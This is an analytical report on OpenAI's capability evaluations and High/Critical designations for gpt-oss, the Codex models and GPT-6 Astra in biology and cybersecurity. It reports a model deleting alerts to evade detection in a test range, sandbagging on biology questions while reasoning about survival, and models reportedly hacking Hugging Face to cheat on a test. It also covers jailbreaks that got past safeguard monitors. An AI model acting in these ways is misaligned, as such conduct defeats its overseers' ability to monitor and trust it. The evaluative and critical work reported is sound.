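| Virology troubleshooting | Average: 40% | Above | Worse |
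| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | PhD experts: 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | Between the two | About level |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | PhD experts: median 42%, consensus 54% | Below both | Worse |
| TroubleshootingBench | PhD experts: 80th percentile 36.4% | Below | Worse |
| Professional hacking challenges | None measured | Little better than the default model | 3 points lower |
| Simulated network attacks | None measured | 0% without help | Also 0% |

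The case that the model is not High in biology depends on two tests in which a model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure and explain it in its own words. The fine-tuned model passed the human comparison on the long-form and virology questions, and it beat most individual experts on tacit knowledge. It still fell well short of the experts at debugging procedures, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for this. OpenAI added that a text-only model is of limited use in laboratory work that depends on sight.

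The cybersecurity result was much clearer. The hacking challenges were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden string of text. A model passed a challenge if any of 12 attempts succeeded. The simulated network attacks required the model to plan and link several steps, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed one unaided. Wallace and colleagues expected a human professional to solve all the network exercises. They took poor scores on these tests as a strong sign that a model lacks skills it would need to attack on its own.

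Further training helped much less in cybersecurity than in biology. Most of the biology gains came from removing refusals and improving the model's use of a web browser. The default model never refused the cybersecurity tests, and browsing rarely helped with them. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as mismanaging time limits, using tools badly and abandoning promising approaches too early. The researchers also estimated that it would need about 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code on their own machines, but so many failures would be hard to hide on a live system.

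OpenAI's model card records SAG's conclusion that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after robust fine-tuning with the company's "field-leading training stack". This was a finding about capability, whereas the designations of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 were precautionary. In their paper, Wallace and colleagues left the final judgment on the risk level to OpenAI's wider process.

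The biology finding is less secure than it sounds, because much of Wallace and colleagues' argument depends on gpt-oss being weaker than o3, which SAG had judged below High in April. But two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High, even though outside testers had found it about level with o3 in biology. The fine-tuned gpt-oss also scored close to o3 on average on SecureBio's benchmarks, although SecureBio's full assessment, which included testing by hand, rated it below o3 for reliability and depth.

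If being about as good as o3 was enough for GPT-5 to get the High label, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was at least a borderline case. OpenAI could fairly defend its finding on gpt-oss by replying that it never found GPT-5 to be High, and that gpt-oss did clearly worse than o3 at debugging procedures. Even so, OpenAI applied a stricter standard to the model it could protect with safeguards than to the one it couldn't.

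### What the outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: SecureBio; METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities; and Daniel Kang, who studies whether AI agents can exploit software flaws. The reviewers saw an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and results from a trial run on o4-mini, and could question the researchers for an hour.

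OpenAI says it acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked as urgent. Most of the changes improved the biology tests. OpenAI added training data closer to the task of debugging procedures, ran a new troubleshooting test whose answers were not online, switched to the latest version of a virology test, and separated failures caused by refusals from failures of ability. It also corrected ProtocolQA, after finding that an earlier version had overestimated the models' performance, and reran all the models on it.

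OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations and explained why:

| Recommendation | OpenAI's reason for declining |
|---|---|
| In every test, let the model produce several candidate answers or actions and choose the best | It had partly tried this elsewhere and expected little further gain |
| Drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds, because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly | The test gave a safety signal that no other test did, and wider changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release |
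| Estimate what an attacker could do by combining gpt-oss with closed models, using the open model where the closed ones refuse | Closed models already answer nearly all of the harmless stand-in questions, so the comparison would reveal little about real malicious tasks |

OpenAI's refusal to drop ProtocolQA matters most for the verdict. METR (2025) noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. If a model has to pass every test before OpenAI considers it High, then ProtocolQA was the main thing keeping o3 and any weaker model below the High threshold. Dropping it would have made a High finding more likely, unless the new TroubleshootingBench had replaced it. OpenAI had a sound reason to keep it, because poor troubleshooting is good evidence against High. But outsiders can't tell how much ProtocolQA affected the verdict, because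 OpenAI has not published how it combines the results.

METR asked about this and marked the request as urgent. It wanted clear criteria for calling a model High, including which expert baselines the model would have to beat. In the model card, OpenAI lists clarifying its criteria among the recommendations it implemented, but METR considers the request only partly addressed. When METR raised it again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. This disagreement probably explains why OpenAI says it adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations and METR counts 8.

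METR's review was also narrow by design. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that bore on catastrophic risk, concerned better elicitation or extra tests, and could be carried out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its account before publication. METR says its conclusions did not change, but that OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper about criteria. The review is good evidence that OpenAI tried hard to draw out the model's ability, but it isn't an independent judgment that the model was below High.

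### The argument from other open models

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models can do in biology, and decided that it would not. It first compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open model, then added two more, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which came out during the work. It found that on most tests at least one of the three scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

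Wallace and colleagues found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model. On TroubleshootingBench, both the fine-tuned and default versions beat all three competitors by a statistically significant margin. On SecureBio's benchmarks, the fine-tuned version was about three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. However, the researchers did not fine-tune the competitors or give them the same tools. An attacker could do both, so the true gap was probably smaller.

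Other open models matter only to added risk, meaning how much more dangerous the world becomes because OpenAI publishes another one. They don't affect whether gpt-oss was High, because the baseline for that threshold in biology is the tools available in 2021.

Under the framework, OpenAI can loosen the required safeguards on the basis of added risk only if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI did not need this provision for gpt-oss, because SAG had found the model below High. Had SAG found otherwise, the provision would have been hard to use, because OpenAI had not claimed that any of the three open models was High. It would also have struggled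 to show that its protections were stronger, since attackers can train the refusals out of gpt-oss too.

Relying on added risk can also miss small increases that add up, a problem OpenAI had raised about its own models when it treated ChatGPT agent as High. With open models, the increases come from different developers, and each can truthfully report that it added little. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well.

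### How long the finding can last

OpenAI's test was unusually demanding, but it reflects one team's work in the summer of 2025. Wallace and colleagues list several ways in which they may have underestimated the worst case. Their training data was small and covered only some of the relevant skills, and they used simple tools. They also focused on improving the model's reasoning, although many dangerous abilities depend more on knowledge. Some scores had margins of error several points wide. However, extra computing at test time added almost nothing on the tests where they tried it, so the obvious ways of getting more out of the model were not producing large gains.

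The attacker's assumed budget was generous for a model of this size. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, that would cost $4.2 million, which is in the same range as the attacker's budget. The assumption about who does the training is more doubtful. METR pointed out that OpenAI had not asked it to consider better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights.

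The harder problem is that elicitation techniques may improve after release. OpenAI promises in its framework to monitor new techniques and reassess its tests as needed. If it hosts a model, it can act on a reassessment by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model. But if a new method made gpt-oss much better at biology in 2027, OpenAI could not recall the copies, even if it changed its verdict. Publishing a model's weights therefore requires a wider margin below High than offering the same model through ChatGPT, and OpenAI has not said what margin it required.

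Later publications support the method more than they test the result. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), developers should treat worst-case tests with hostile fine-tuning as a necessary step before releasing weights, and current safeguards typically fail against the full range of changes that users can make to an open model. METR's October 2025 review examined OpenAI's methodology but did not retest the released model. The version of the paper that Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) published at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine-learning conference, reports the same main findings, but one sentence in its abstract changed. The 2025 version said that the results contributed to the decision to release, while the 2026 version says that they led the researchers to believe the "net new harm" was limited.

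These publications don't establish whether the biology finding still holds. To check properly, outsiders would need to fine-tune gpt-oss with newer tools and compare it with the same experts on the two troubleshooting tests, where the 2025 version fell short. Wallace and colleagues expected the method to stop clearing models eventually. They wrote that if capabilities kept growing at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High, and safe releases would then need new techniques, such as ways to prevent users from training a model for dangerous tasks.

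## GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.3-Codex: the High threshold in cybersecurity

OpenAI has published a more explicit rule for cybersecurity than for biology. A model must beat a pass mark on each of three tests before OpenAI will consider it High. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, did not meet this requirement. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests and became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity.

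### Three tests for three skills

OpenAI chose the tests by looking at past attacks. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the company explains that it studied cyber incidents that had caused severe harm and found that each one had demanded three skills. The attackers had to find advanced flaws that mattered in practice, run an attack from start to finish, and work consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. Each test is a proxy for one of these skills:

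| Test | What the model has to do | How OpenAI scores it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag puzzles | Break into a deliberately vulnerable system in at least two linked steps and retrieve a hidden string | A puzzle counts as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds | Realistic campaigns, because the puzzle's designer has fixed the route in advance |
| CVE-Bench, a public benchmark | Find and exploit real flaws in web applications, without seeing the source code or a description of the flaw | The success rate of single attempts | Flaws in operating systems, which are of wider use to attackers |
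| Cyber Range | Plan and carry out a long attack on a simulated network | A scenario counts as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeds | Defenders who notice and respond, and the clutter of a real network |

A model's results depend on the scoring rules as well as the tasks. A model that succeeds at a given task one time in five would pass a Cyber Range scenario of that difficulty about 97% of the time, because it gets 16 tries, but would score only 20% on CVE-Bench. The puzzles and the Cyber Range therefore measure what a model can do at its best, while CVE-Bench measures how reliably it succeeds. OpenAI measures reliability because an attacker whose tool keeps failing spends more money and is easier to detect.

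OpenAI describes excellent results on all three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for High, so failing any one of them rules a model out. Passing all three is not sufficient because of the gaps in the last column. The framework's High threshold refers to "reasonably hardened" targets, but none of the tests includes an actively defended target, so a model could pass them all and still fail against a company with a competent security team.

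It is harder to see why a model should have to pass all three tests to count as High. OpenAI's definition of High has two parts joined by "or": automating whole attacks, or automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws. A model that could reliably find and exploit flaws in widely used software would meet the second part, but it would stay below High if it failed the simulated network test. OpenAI argues that past attacks needed all three skills, but people carried out those attacks, and a criminal group with an excellent flaw-finding model could supply the other skills itself. A model may also fail a test only because the testers didn't bring out its full ability.

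### November 2025: GPT-5.1-Codex-Max stays below High

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the first model OpenAI trained to use compaction. When the model fills its context window (the amount of text it can take into account at once), it condenses its work so far and continues in a new window. Hacking tasks produce long logs and many dead ends, so they fill a context window quickly. OpenAI let the model use up to ten windows in its tests.

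GPT-5 scored 27% on the capture-the-flag puzzles in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. In the Cyber Range, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed six of the eight scenarios that OpenAI scored and partly solved another through an unintended misconfiguration. GPT-5 had failed all four scenarios that both models attempted.

OpenAI reported that the model still missed its thresholds for potentially High capability on both the puzzles and CVE-Bench. The pass mark for the puzzles must therefore have been above 76%. OpenAI explained the CVE-Bench result more fully, reasoning that a model that still makes even occasional mistakes can't support the kind of large-scale operation that defines High.

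Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found much less progress. It gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a separate set of hacking challenges and judged it about as capable as GPT-5 or slightly weaker. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 medium challenges and 1 hard one. Irregular concluded that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker, and found no sign that it could automate attacks on reasonably hardened targets.

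Compaction probably explains most of this disagreement. If so, much of the jump from 27% to 76% came from the model's new ability to keep working for longer, and an outside tester who didn't reproduce that setup would have missed it. Irregular had access to the feature but too little time to experiment with it properly. SAG seems to have drawn a similar lesson. It found that the model did not meet the criteria for High, but advised OpenAI to make sure third parties were getting the full capability out of its models.

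SAG also recommended harder cybersecurity tests, faster investment in safeguards, and an inquiry into whether OpenAI should look for cyber harm in ways other than the two in its definition of High. The last recommendation suggests that SAG was not sure the definition covered every route to severe harm.

OpenAI expected its models to cross the High threshold in cybersecurity "in the near future". It had said almost the same about biology before ChatGPT agent became the first model it treated as High in that field. It then treated GPT-5 as High in biology too, although it judged the model just short of the threshold. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was just as close to the cybersecurity threshold, but OpenAI labelled it "not High". This may be because the model had failed the explicit rule, or because the cybersecurity safeguards were not finished. OpenAI later said the safeguards took months of work, and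 its main campaigns to find ways around them began only in December.

### Planning as if every model could be High

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (10 December 2025) reported the two puzzle scores and announced that the company was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High'". This committed OpenAI to preparing for that possibility without labelling every new model High. In the system card for its next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI still placed the model below High but repeated that it expected models to cross the threshold soon.

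The December post also described High differently. Under its wording, a High model could either develop working exploits for unknown flaws that let an attacker into well-defended systems remotely, or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. The post's standard for intrusions is easier to meet than the framework's, which requires the model to automate such operations. Its standard for exploits is harder to meet, because the framework requires only that the flaws be "operationally relevant", not that they be unknown or in well-defended systems. The same model could therefore be judged High under one description but not the other. OpenAI's system cards for later models went back to the framework's wording.

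### February 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex passes all three

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it "cannot be certain" the model has the capabilities that define High, but that it was treating the model as High anyway. The model had reached the pass marks on all three tests, which the card calls "canary thresholds", so OpenAI could not rule out that it was High.

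| Test | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag puzzles | 76% | Level with GPT-5.3-Codex | Passed |
| CVE-Bench | Failed | 87% | 90%, passed |
| Cyber Range, 15 scenarios | 60% | 53% | 80%, passed |
| OpenAI's decision | Not High | Not High | Treated as High |

On two of the tests, GPT-5.3-Codex was hardly better than GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had kept below High because it wasn't consistent enough. OpenAI associates consistency with CVE-Bench. If that is the test GPT-5.2-Codex failed, the pass mark lay between its score of 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex's 90%. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three successes in 102 attempts. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size between two equally good models.

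The Cyber Range shows a clearer improvement. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios, four more than GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI's account of how it did so is more persuasive than the percentage:

- In one scenario, the model had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy of the program, work out how it functioned and then take over the server. Earlier models had succeeded only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses they needed for the exploit.
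- In another, it had to control a machine through an unreliable connection, repeatedly testing which channels still worked. OpenAI had not seen an earlier model do this reliably.
- A scenario about getting past a firewall depended on a flaw from 2025, and OpenAI had originally meant to let models look it up online. GPT-5.3-Codex found the flaw without web access, by probing the service.

The model also found weaknesses in the test itself. In a scenario about evading security software, it set off too many alarms and the system locked it out. It then found a key in a log file, used it to get into the alarm system, deleted the alerts and retrieved the hidden string. OpenAI fixed the flaw and the model kept trying similar tricks without success, so this scenario counts as one of its three failures. A real intruder might also delete the alerts, and doing so is arguably better evidence of hacking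 ability than an intended solution, because nobody had laid out the path in advance.

Irregular's results again point in a different direction. It compared three OpenAI models on its own challenges:

| Irregular's challenges | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

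GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general-purpose model that OpenAI had not treated as High in cybersecurity, matched or beat GPT-5.3-Codex in every row. Irregular ran the models with different software, which may account for some of the gap. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks that require many decisions, GPT-5.3-Codex solved no challenges and GPT-5.2 Thinking solved one. These results alone would have given an outsider no reason to treat GPT-5.3-Codex differently from earlier models.

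The test closest to real conditions came from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had early access. Its specialists used the model to find new bugs in real software, both open and proprietary, and the model was still making progress after tens of hours. This result is directly relevant to the part of the High definition about discovering flaws that matter, but it doesn't meet that definition, because experts were directing the work, finding a bug is easier than exploiting it, and OpenAI did not report how serious the bugs were. OpenAI mentions CAISI's work in the system card's safeguards section, and its stated reasons for the High designation don't rely on it.

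OpenAI's decision was sound under its own rule. The model had passed every test, and after that the rule does not let OpenAI firmly conclude that a model is not High. But Sam Altman was less careful in public than OpenAI was in the system card, calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). People who saw only his post would have thought OpenAI had established the capability.

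### What the label cost

Safeguards are a bigger burden in cybersecurity than in biology, because defenders, such as testers hired to break into a client's network, need most of the same help as attackers. Blocking all of that help would harm defenders, so OpenAI tried to distinguish between users as well as between requests. It trained the model to refuse clearly harmful actions, monitored conversations with a two-stage system like ChatGPT agent's, and tracked suspicious behaviour by account. Logged-in users got the advanced capabilities by default, but those who often used the riskier ones had to verify their identity through Trusted Access for Cyber.

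Testers found ways around these safeguards. OpenAI had testers spend 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, and they found six that worked completely against the monitor. In a separate exercise, testers found 132 examples of harmful content that the monitor failed to block. The UK AI Security Institute built a single-message universal jailbreak in about ten hours. It worked on about 78% of the test requests when allowed up to 200 tries per request.

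OpenAI decided to launch the model first and fix the six jailbreaks afterwards. It argued that finding such jailbreaks takes a lot of effort, and that its monitoring could still catch a user who succeeded. SAG accepted that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. That judgment is defensible for a model that may not be High. It would be harder to defend if OpenAI had shown that the model was High, and the framework doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

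### The dispute over misalignment safeguards

Within days of the launch, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. OpenAI denied the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The accusation had legal weight because a California law that took effect in January 2026 had made companies' published safety frameworks binding.

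The complaint concerned safeguards against misalignment. The framework's table of safeguards requires these, at the High standard described in Appendix C.2, "for large-scale internal deployment" of a model that is High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have them in place for GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were not required. It pointed to a neighbouring column of the same table, which describes the risk that models able to get past OpenAI's technical controls could, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", undermine its ability to manage every other risk. Long-range autonomy, one of the framework's Research Categories, is the ability to carry out a long enough series of actions to cause a High-level harm, such as a cyberattack, without a human directing them. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized"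 the wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models with both capabilities, and would make that clear in future versions.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. According to Nolan, the Midas Project added that OpenAI ought to have cleared up any ambiguity before the launch.

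OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. Under the framework, staff are to choose safeguards by first identifying how a risk could come about in a particular deployment, and then addressing those routes. If this harm can come about only through long-range autonomy, a model without that autonomy needs no safeguards against the harm. The heading over the safeguards column also describes its contents as "guidelines". The framework's entry on long-range autonomy calls for a "misalignment" safeguards report for any model that is High or Critical in any category. This makes most sense if it applies only to models that already have the autonomy, because otherwise it would require such a report for biology, where the main table lists no misalignment safeguards.

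The Midas Project's reading fits the wording better. The line uses the word "require" and sets one condition, large-scale internal deployment. Since OpenAI included that condition, it evidently could have added autonomy as another, but it did not.

Appendix C.2, to which the requirement refers, lists five claims that OpenAI can use to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient. The first is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", and the suggested evidence is a set of long-range autonomy tests showing that the model can't act autonomously in the way the threat model describes. Under the framework, missing autonomy is therefore a way of meeting the requirement, but OpenAI treated it as a reason why the requirement didn't apply. Under the framework's approach, OpenAI would have had to produce the evidence in a Safeguards Report and SAG would have had to judge it.

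OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a public test of command-line work. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown long-range autonomy on those proxies and that internal experts, including SAG, had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

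The strongest objection to OpenAI's position applies whichever reading is right. OpenAI applied the High label because it could not rule out that the model could automate cyberattacks from start to finish. It's hard to see how OpenAI could then be confident enough to set aside long-range autonomy, which means being able to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction. The two capabilities overlap heavily, though they aren't identical, since a person may still choose the target of an automated attack, and long-range autonomy can include tricking people as well as computers.

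Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, told GPT-5.3-Codex to sabotage another model covertly, for example by inserting a hidden backdoor. The best of ten attempts averaged 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and the model outperformed human experts. Apollo noted that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rest mainly on a model's inability to do harm. The tasks were short and took place in a closed environment, and the model was following instructions, so the results are evidence of skill but not of a wish to do harm. Apollo also found low but non-zero rates of covert behaviour. In some cases, the model deliberately underperformed on biology and chemistry questions while reasoning about "optimizing for survival".

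OpenAI did have one relevant protection, a system that reviews what its models do when staff use them internally. OpenAI found no sign in this monitoring that GPT-5.3-Codex was inclined to misbehave. But the review happens after the fact, and OpenAI wrote that it wouldn't be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. If the Midas Project is right about the requirement, OpenAI in effect admitted that it had not met it.

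OpenAI could also have argued that its framework required no safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, but it did not. The framework requires safeguards for systems that "reach High capability", and OpenAI never found that GPT-5.3-Codex did. On a strict reading, any safeguards applied after a precautionary High designation would therefore be voluntary, which would make such designations nearly meaningless as commitments. OpenAI wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards", so it needed a reason to leave one set of them out, and it relied on the autonomy argument.

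California's attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not comment on any investigation or confirm whether there was one. A few months later, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reportedly to find information that would let them cheat on an internal test (Fortune, 2026). Misalignment safeguards are meant to prevent this kind of event. The hack doesn't settle what the 2025 text required, but it weakens the case for waiting until tests of autonomy are reliable before applying those safeguards.

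### GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

After GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI began extending the High label from its coding models to its general-purpose ones, starting with GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) repeats the precautionary wording, including that OpenAI "cannot be certain" the model has the capabilities. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5.3-Codex on CVE-Bench and passed 11 Cyber Range scenarios instead of 12, but it met all three canary thresholds.

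Between February and March, OpenAI's own scores fell a little, but Irregular's results on CyScenarioBench, an outside test of realistic attacks, strengthened the case for High. GPT-5.4 solved 5 of the 11 challenges, where GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none, though it succeeded in only 11% of attempts on average. Irregular took this as a sign that GPT-5.4 was better at long operations that require planning and recovery from mistakes. The designation did not change, because a model that has passed all three tests already qualifies as High.

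GPT-5.5 followed on 23 April. OpenAI wrote in its system card that it was treating the model as "High capability in the Cybersecurity domain, but below Critical", and strengthened the safeguards to match its greater ability. On 5 May the company extended this treatment to its faster, lighter line of chat models (*GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, 2026). In July it did the same for the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol (the new flagship), Terra and Luna. OpenAI had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity five months earlier, with GPT-5.3-Codex.

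OpenAI continued to say that it was "treating" its models as High, rather than announcing that they had reached High. It had used that verb for GPT-5.3-Codex, and used it again in the GPT-5.5 card and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). High had become the default label for its main models, as it had in biology.

Once OpenAI assumed High, the remaining question was whether a model might be Critical, and here its wording was much less cautious. It said that GPT-5.5 "does not have the capability" to develop working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. This statement covered only one of the framework's two routes to Critical and left out the other, new attack strategies. Tests also can't support such a flat denial if, as the framework holds, they show only the minimum a model can do.

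By the summer, OpenAI had reason to regret such confidence. Its co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the Hugging Face incident showed the company had underestimated what its models could do in real cyber operations. In August, OpenAI applied the "cannot rule out" reasoning to the Critical threshold for the first time when it assessed its upcoming model Astra.

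## GPT-6 Astra in biology: High kept as a precaution, Critical ruled out

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. In biology, the company's position had barely changed since July 2025, when it first treated a model as High without having established that the model had reached that level. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI again applies the High label as a precaution and concludes that the model doesn't need the Critical one.

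OpenAI's reason for the precaution had changed, though. It had defended the High label for ChatGPT agent by citing a run of small improvements, and for GPT-5 by citing its own readiness for later models. For Astra it cited test scores, which were above the indicative threshold on three of four tests. It added that further laboratory studies of how much models help people might eventually change the conclusion.

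OpenAI is inconsistent about how firm that conclusion is. In the summary of the card's Preparedness chapter, it writes that it "determined" that Astra reaches High in biology and chemistry. In the biology section, it describes the High classification as a precaution, which is all the evidence supports.

### Four tests of laboratory skill

OpenAI's working hypothesis is that a novice trying to make a known biological threat would mostly get stuck at the laboratory bench, on knowledge that people acquire only by doing the work and on finding out why an experiment failed. Four written tests measure those skills. Astra's results were:

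| Test | Indicative threshold | Raw score | Refusals counted as correct | Refused questions left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% | 60.2% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended, 108 questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% | 43.1% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, 60 questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% | 86.4% |
| TroubleshootingBench, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% | 57.0% |

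OpenAI published the thresholds and the first two scores, and the last column is calculated from them by division. Astra refuses some of the questions, so OpenAI uses probes (automatic detectors) to find the refusals and counts every one as a right answer. It calls the result a conservative upper bound. That is true for refusals, but better prompts or tools might also have turned some of Astra's wrong answers into right ones.

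The last column assumes that Astra would have done as well on the questions it refused as on the ones it answered. SecureBio scores its own benchmarks this way.

The choice between these methods changes the outcome only on the tacit knowledge test. Astra was above the threshold on the virology test and TroubleshootingBench without any adjustment, and below it on ProtocolQA even with the most generous one. On the tacit knowledge test, it answered 44 of the 60 questions and got 38 right, short of the 48 it needed. The other 16 were refusals, including partial answers that avoided the dangerous part, and counting them as correct raised the total to 54.

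| Assumption about the 16 refused questions | Total correct out of 60 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Astra would get all of them wrong | 38 | 63.3% |
| It would guess at random among four options | 42 | 70.0% |
| It would get ten right, just enough to reach the threshold | 48 | 80.0% |
| It would do as well as on the other 44 | 51.8 | 86.4% |
| It would get all of them right | 54 | 90.0% |

Astra would miss the threshold only if its success rate fell from 86% on the questions it answered to below 62.5% on the ones it refused. So large a drop seems unlikely, though it is possible because Astra presumably refused the questions that looked most dangerous, and it may know less about those topics. OpenAI was probably right to count this test as a pass, by a margin nearer six points than ten. It could have checked by giving the 60 questions to a helpful-only version of Astra, as it did with most of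 the tests for the Critical level.

Because refusals count as correct, the score rises as a model becomes more cautious, and a model that refused everything would score 100%. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the very large jumps in its reported scores to safety training. The adjusted score is a sensible way to avoid missing a dangerous model, but it can't show whether one model is more capable than the last.

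### Where the pass marks come from

On three of the tests, the threshold is the score of an expert at about the 80th percentile. For the virology test, OpenAI took published results from 36 virologists, whose 78th-percentile score was 30.8%, and rounded up. It tested 19 scientists for ProtocolQA and 12 for TroubleshootingBench. With only 12 people, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score, so a different group could have moved the threshold by several points.

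The tacit knowledge test has a different kind of threshold. OpenAI took the experts' most common answer to each question and marked those answers as if one person had given them. This group score, 80%, is much higher than most of the experts scored alone. Their 80th percentile was 63%, almost exactly Astra's raw score. If OpenAI had used the same kind of threshold as on the other tests, Astra would have roughly matched it before any adjustment for refusals.

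The card doesn't give a rule for combining the four results. In cybersecurity, a model that failed any one of OpenAI's three tests stayed below High. Under that rule, Astra's ProtocolQA result alone would have kept it below High in biology, so OpenAI evidently doesn't apply the rule there. That makes its April 2025 judgment on o3 harder to explain, because METR, apparently using a lower bar for tacit knowledge, counted o3 above the expert baselines on every biology test except ProtocolQA.

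OpenAI also thinks that two of the three tests Astra passed, the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, may be saturated or close to it. It raised the same concern in the GPT-5.6 card in July and is considering retiring both tests. TroubleshootingBench could be saturated even at scores of 48% or 63%, because a test can stop distinguishing between models well short of 100% if its remaining questions are flawed or ambiguous.

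Keeping these tests would not help OpenAI much, because a test that every new model passes cannot support a finding of "not High". Without the two doubtful tests, OpenAI would be left with the virology test, where Astra scored far above the threshold, and ProtocolQA, where it still scored below it.

ProtocolQA is an odd test to depend on. Astra's raw score of 41% is no better than the 43% OpenAI reported for o3 in April 2025, a figure it later lowered. OpenAI's models may have made little progress at explaining what went wrong in a published procedure, which would be good evidence against High, or the test may be a poor one. The median scientist scored only 42%, which suggests some questions are unclear or the marking is very strict.

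SecureBio's results show a similar plateau on written knowledge. Astra got the highest scores SecureBio had seen on its virology test, 57.8% on the original version and 57.7% on a newer one. But it was about level with GPT-5.6 Sol on questions about human pathogens (65.9% against 66.5%) and behind Sol on rare expert knowledge (61.6% against 67.6%).

### Whether laboratory studies could lift the High label

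Unlike these tests, the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) had novices do laboratory work. The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience safety training and four hours of practice with language models, then randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks modelled on reverse genetics, a standard workflow in virology.

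About 5% of the group with the models completed the workflow, which was the main outcome, compared with about 7% of the group without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The group with the models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either. Hong and colleagues pooled the data and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

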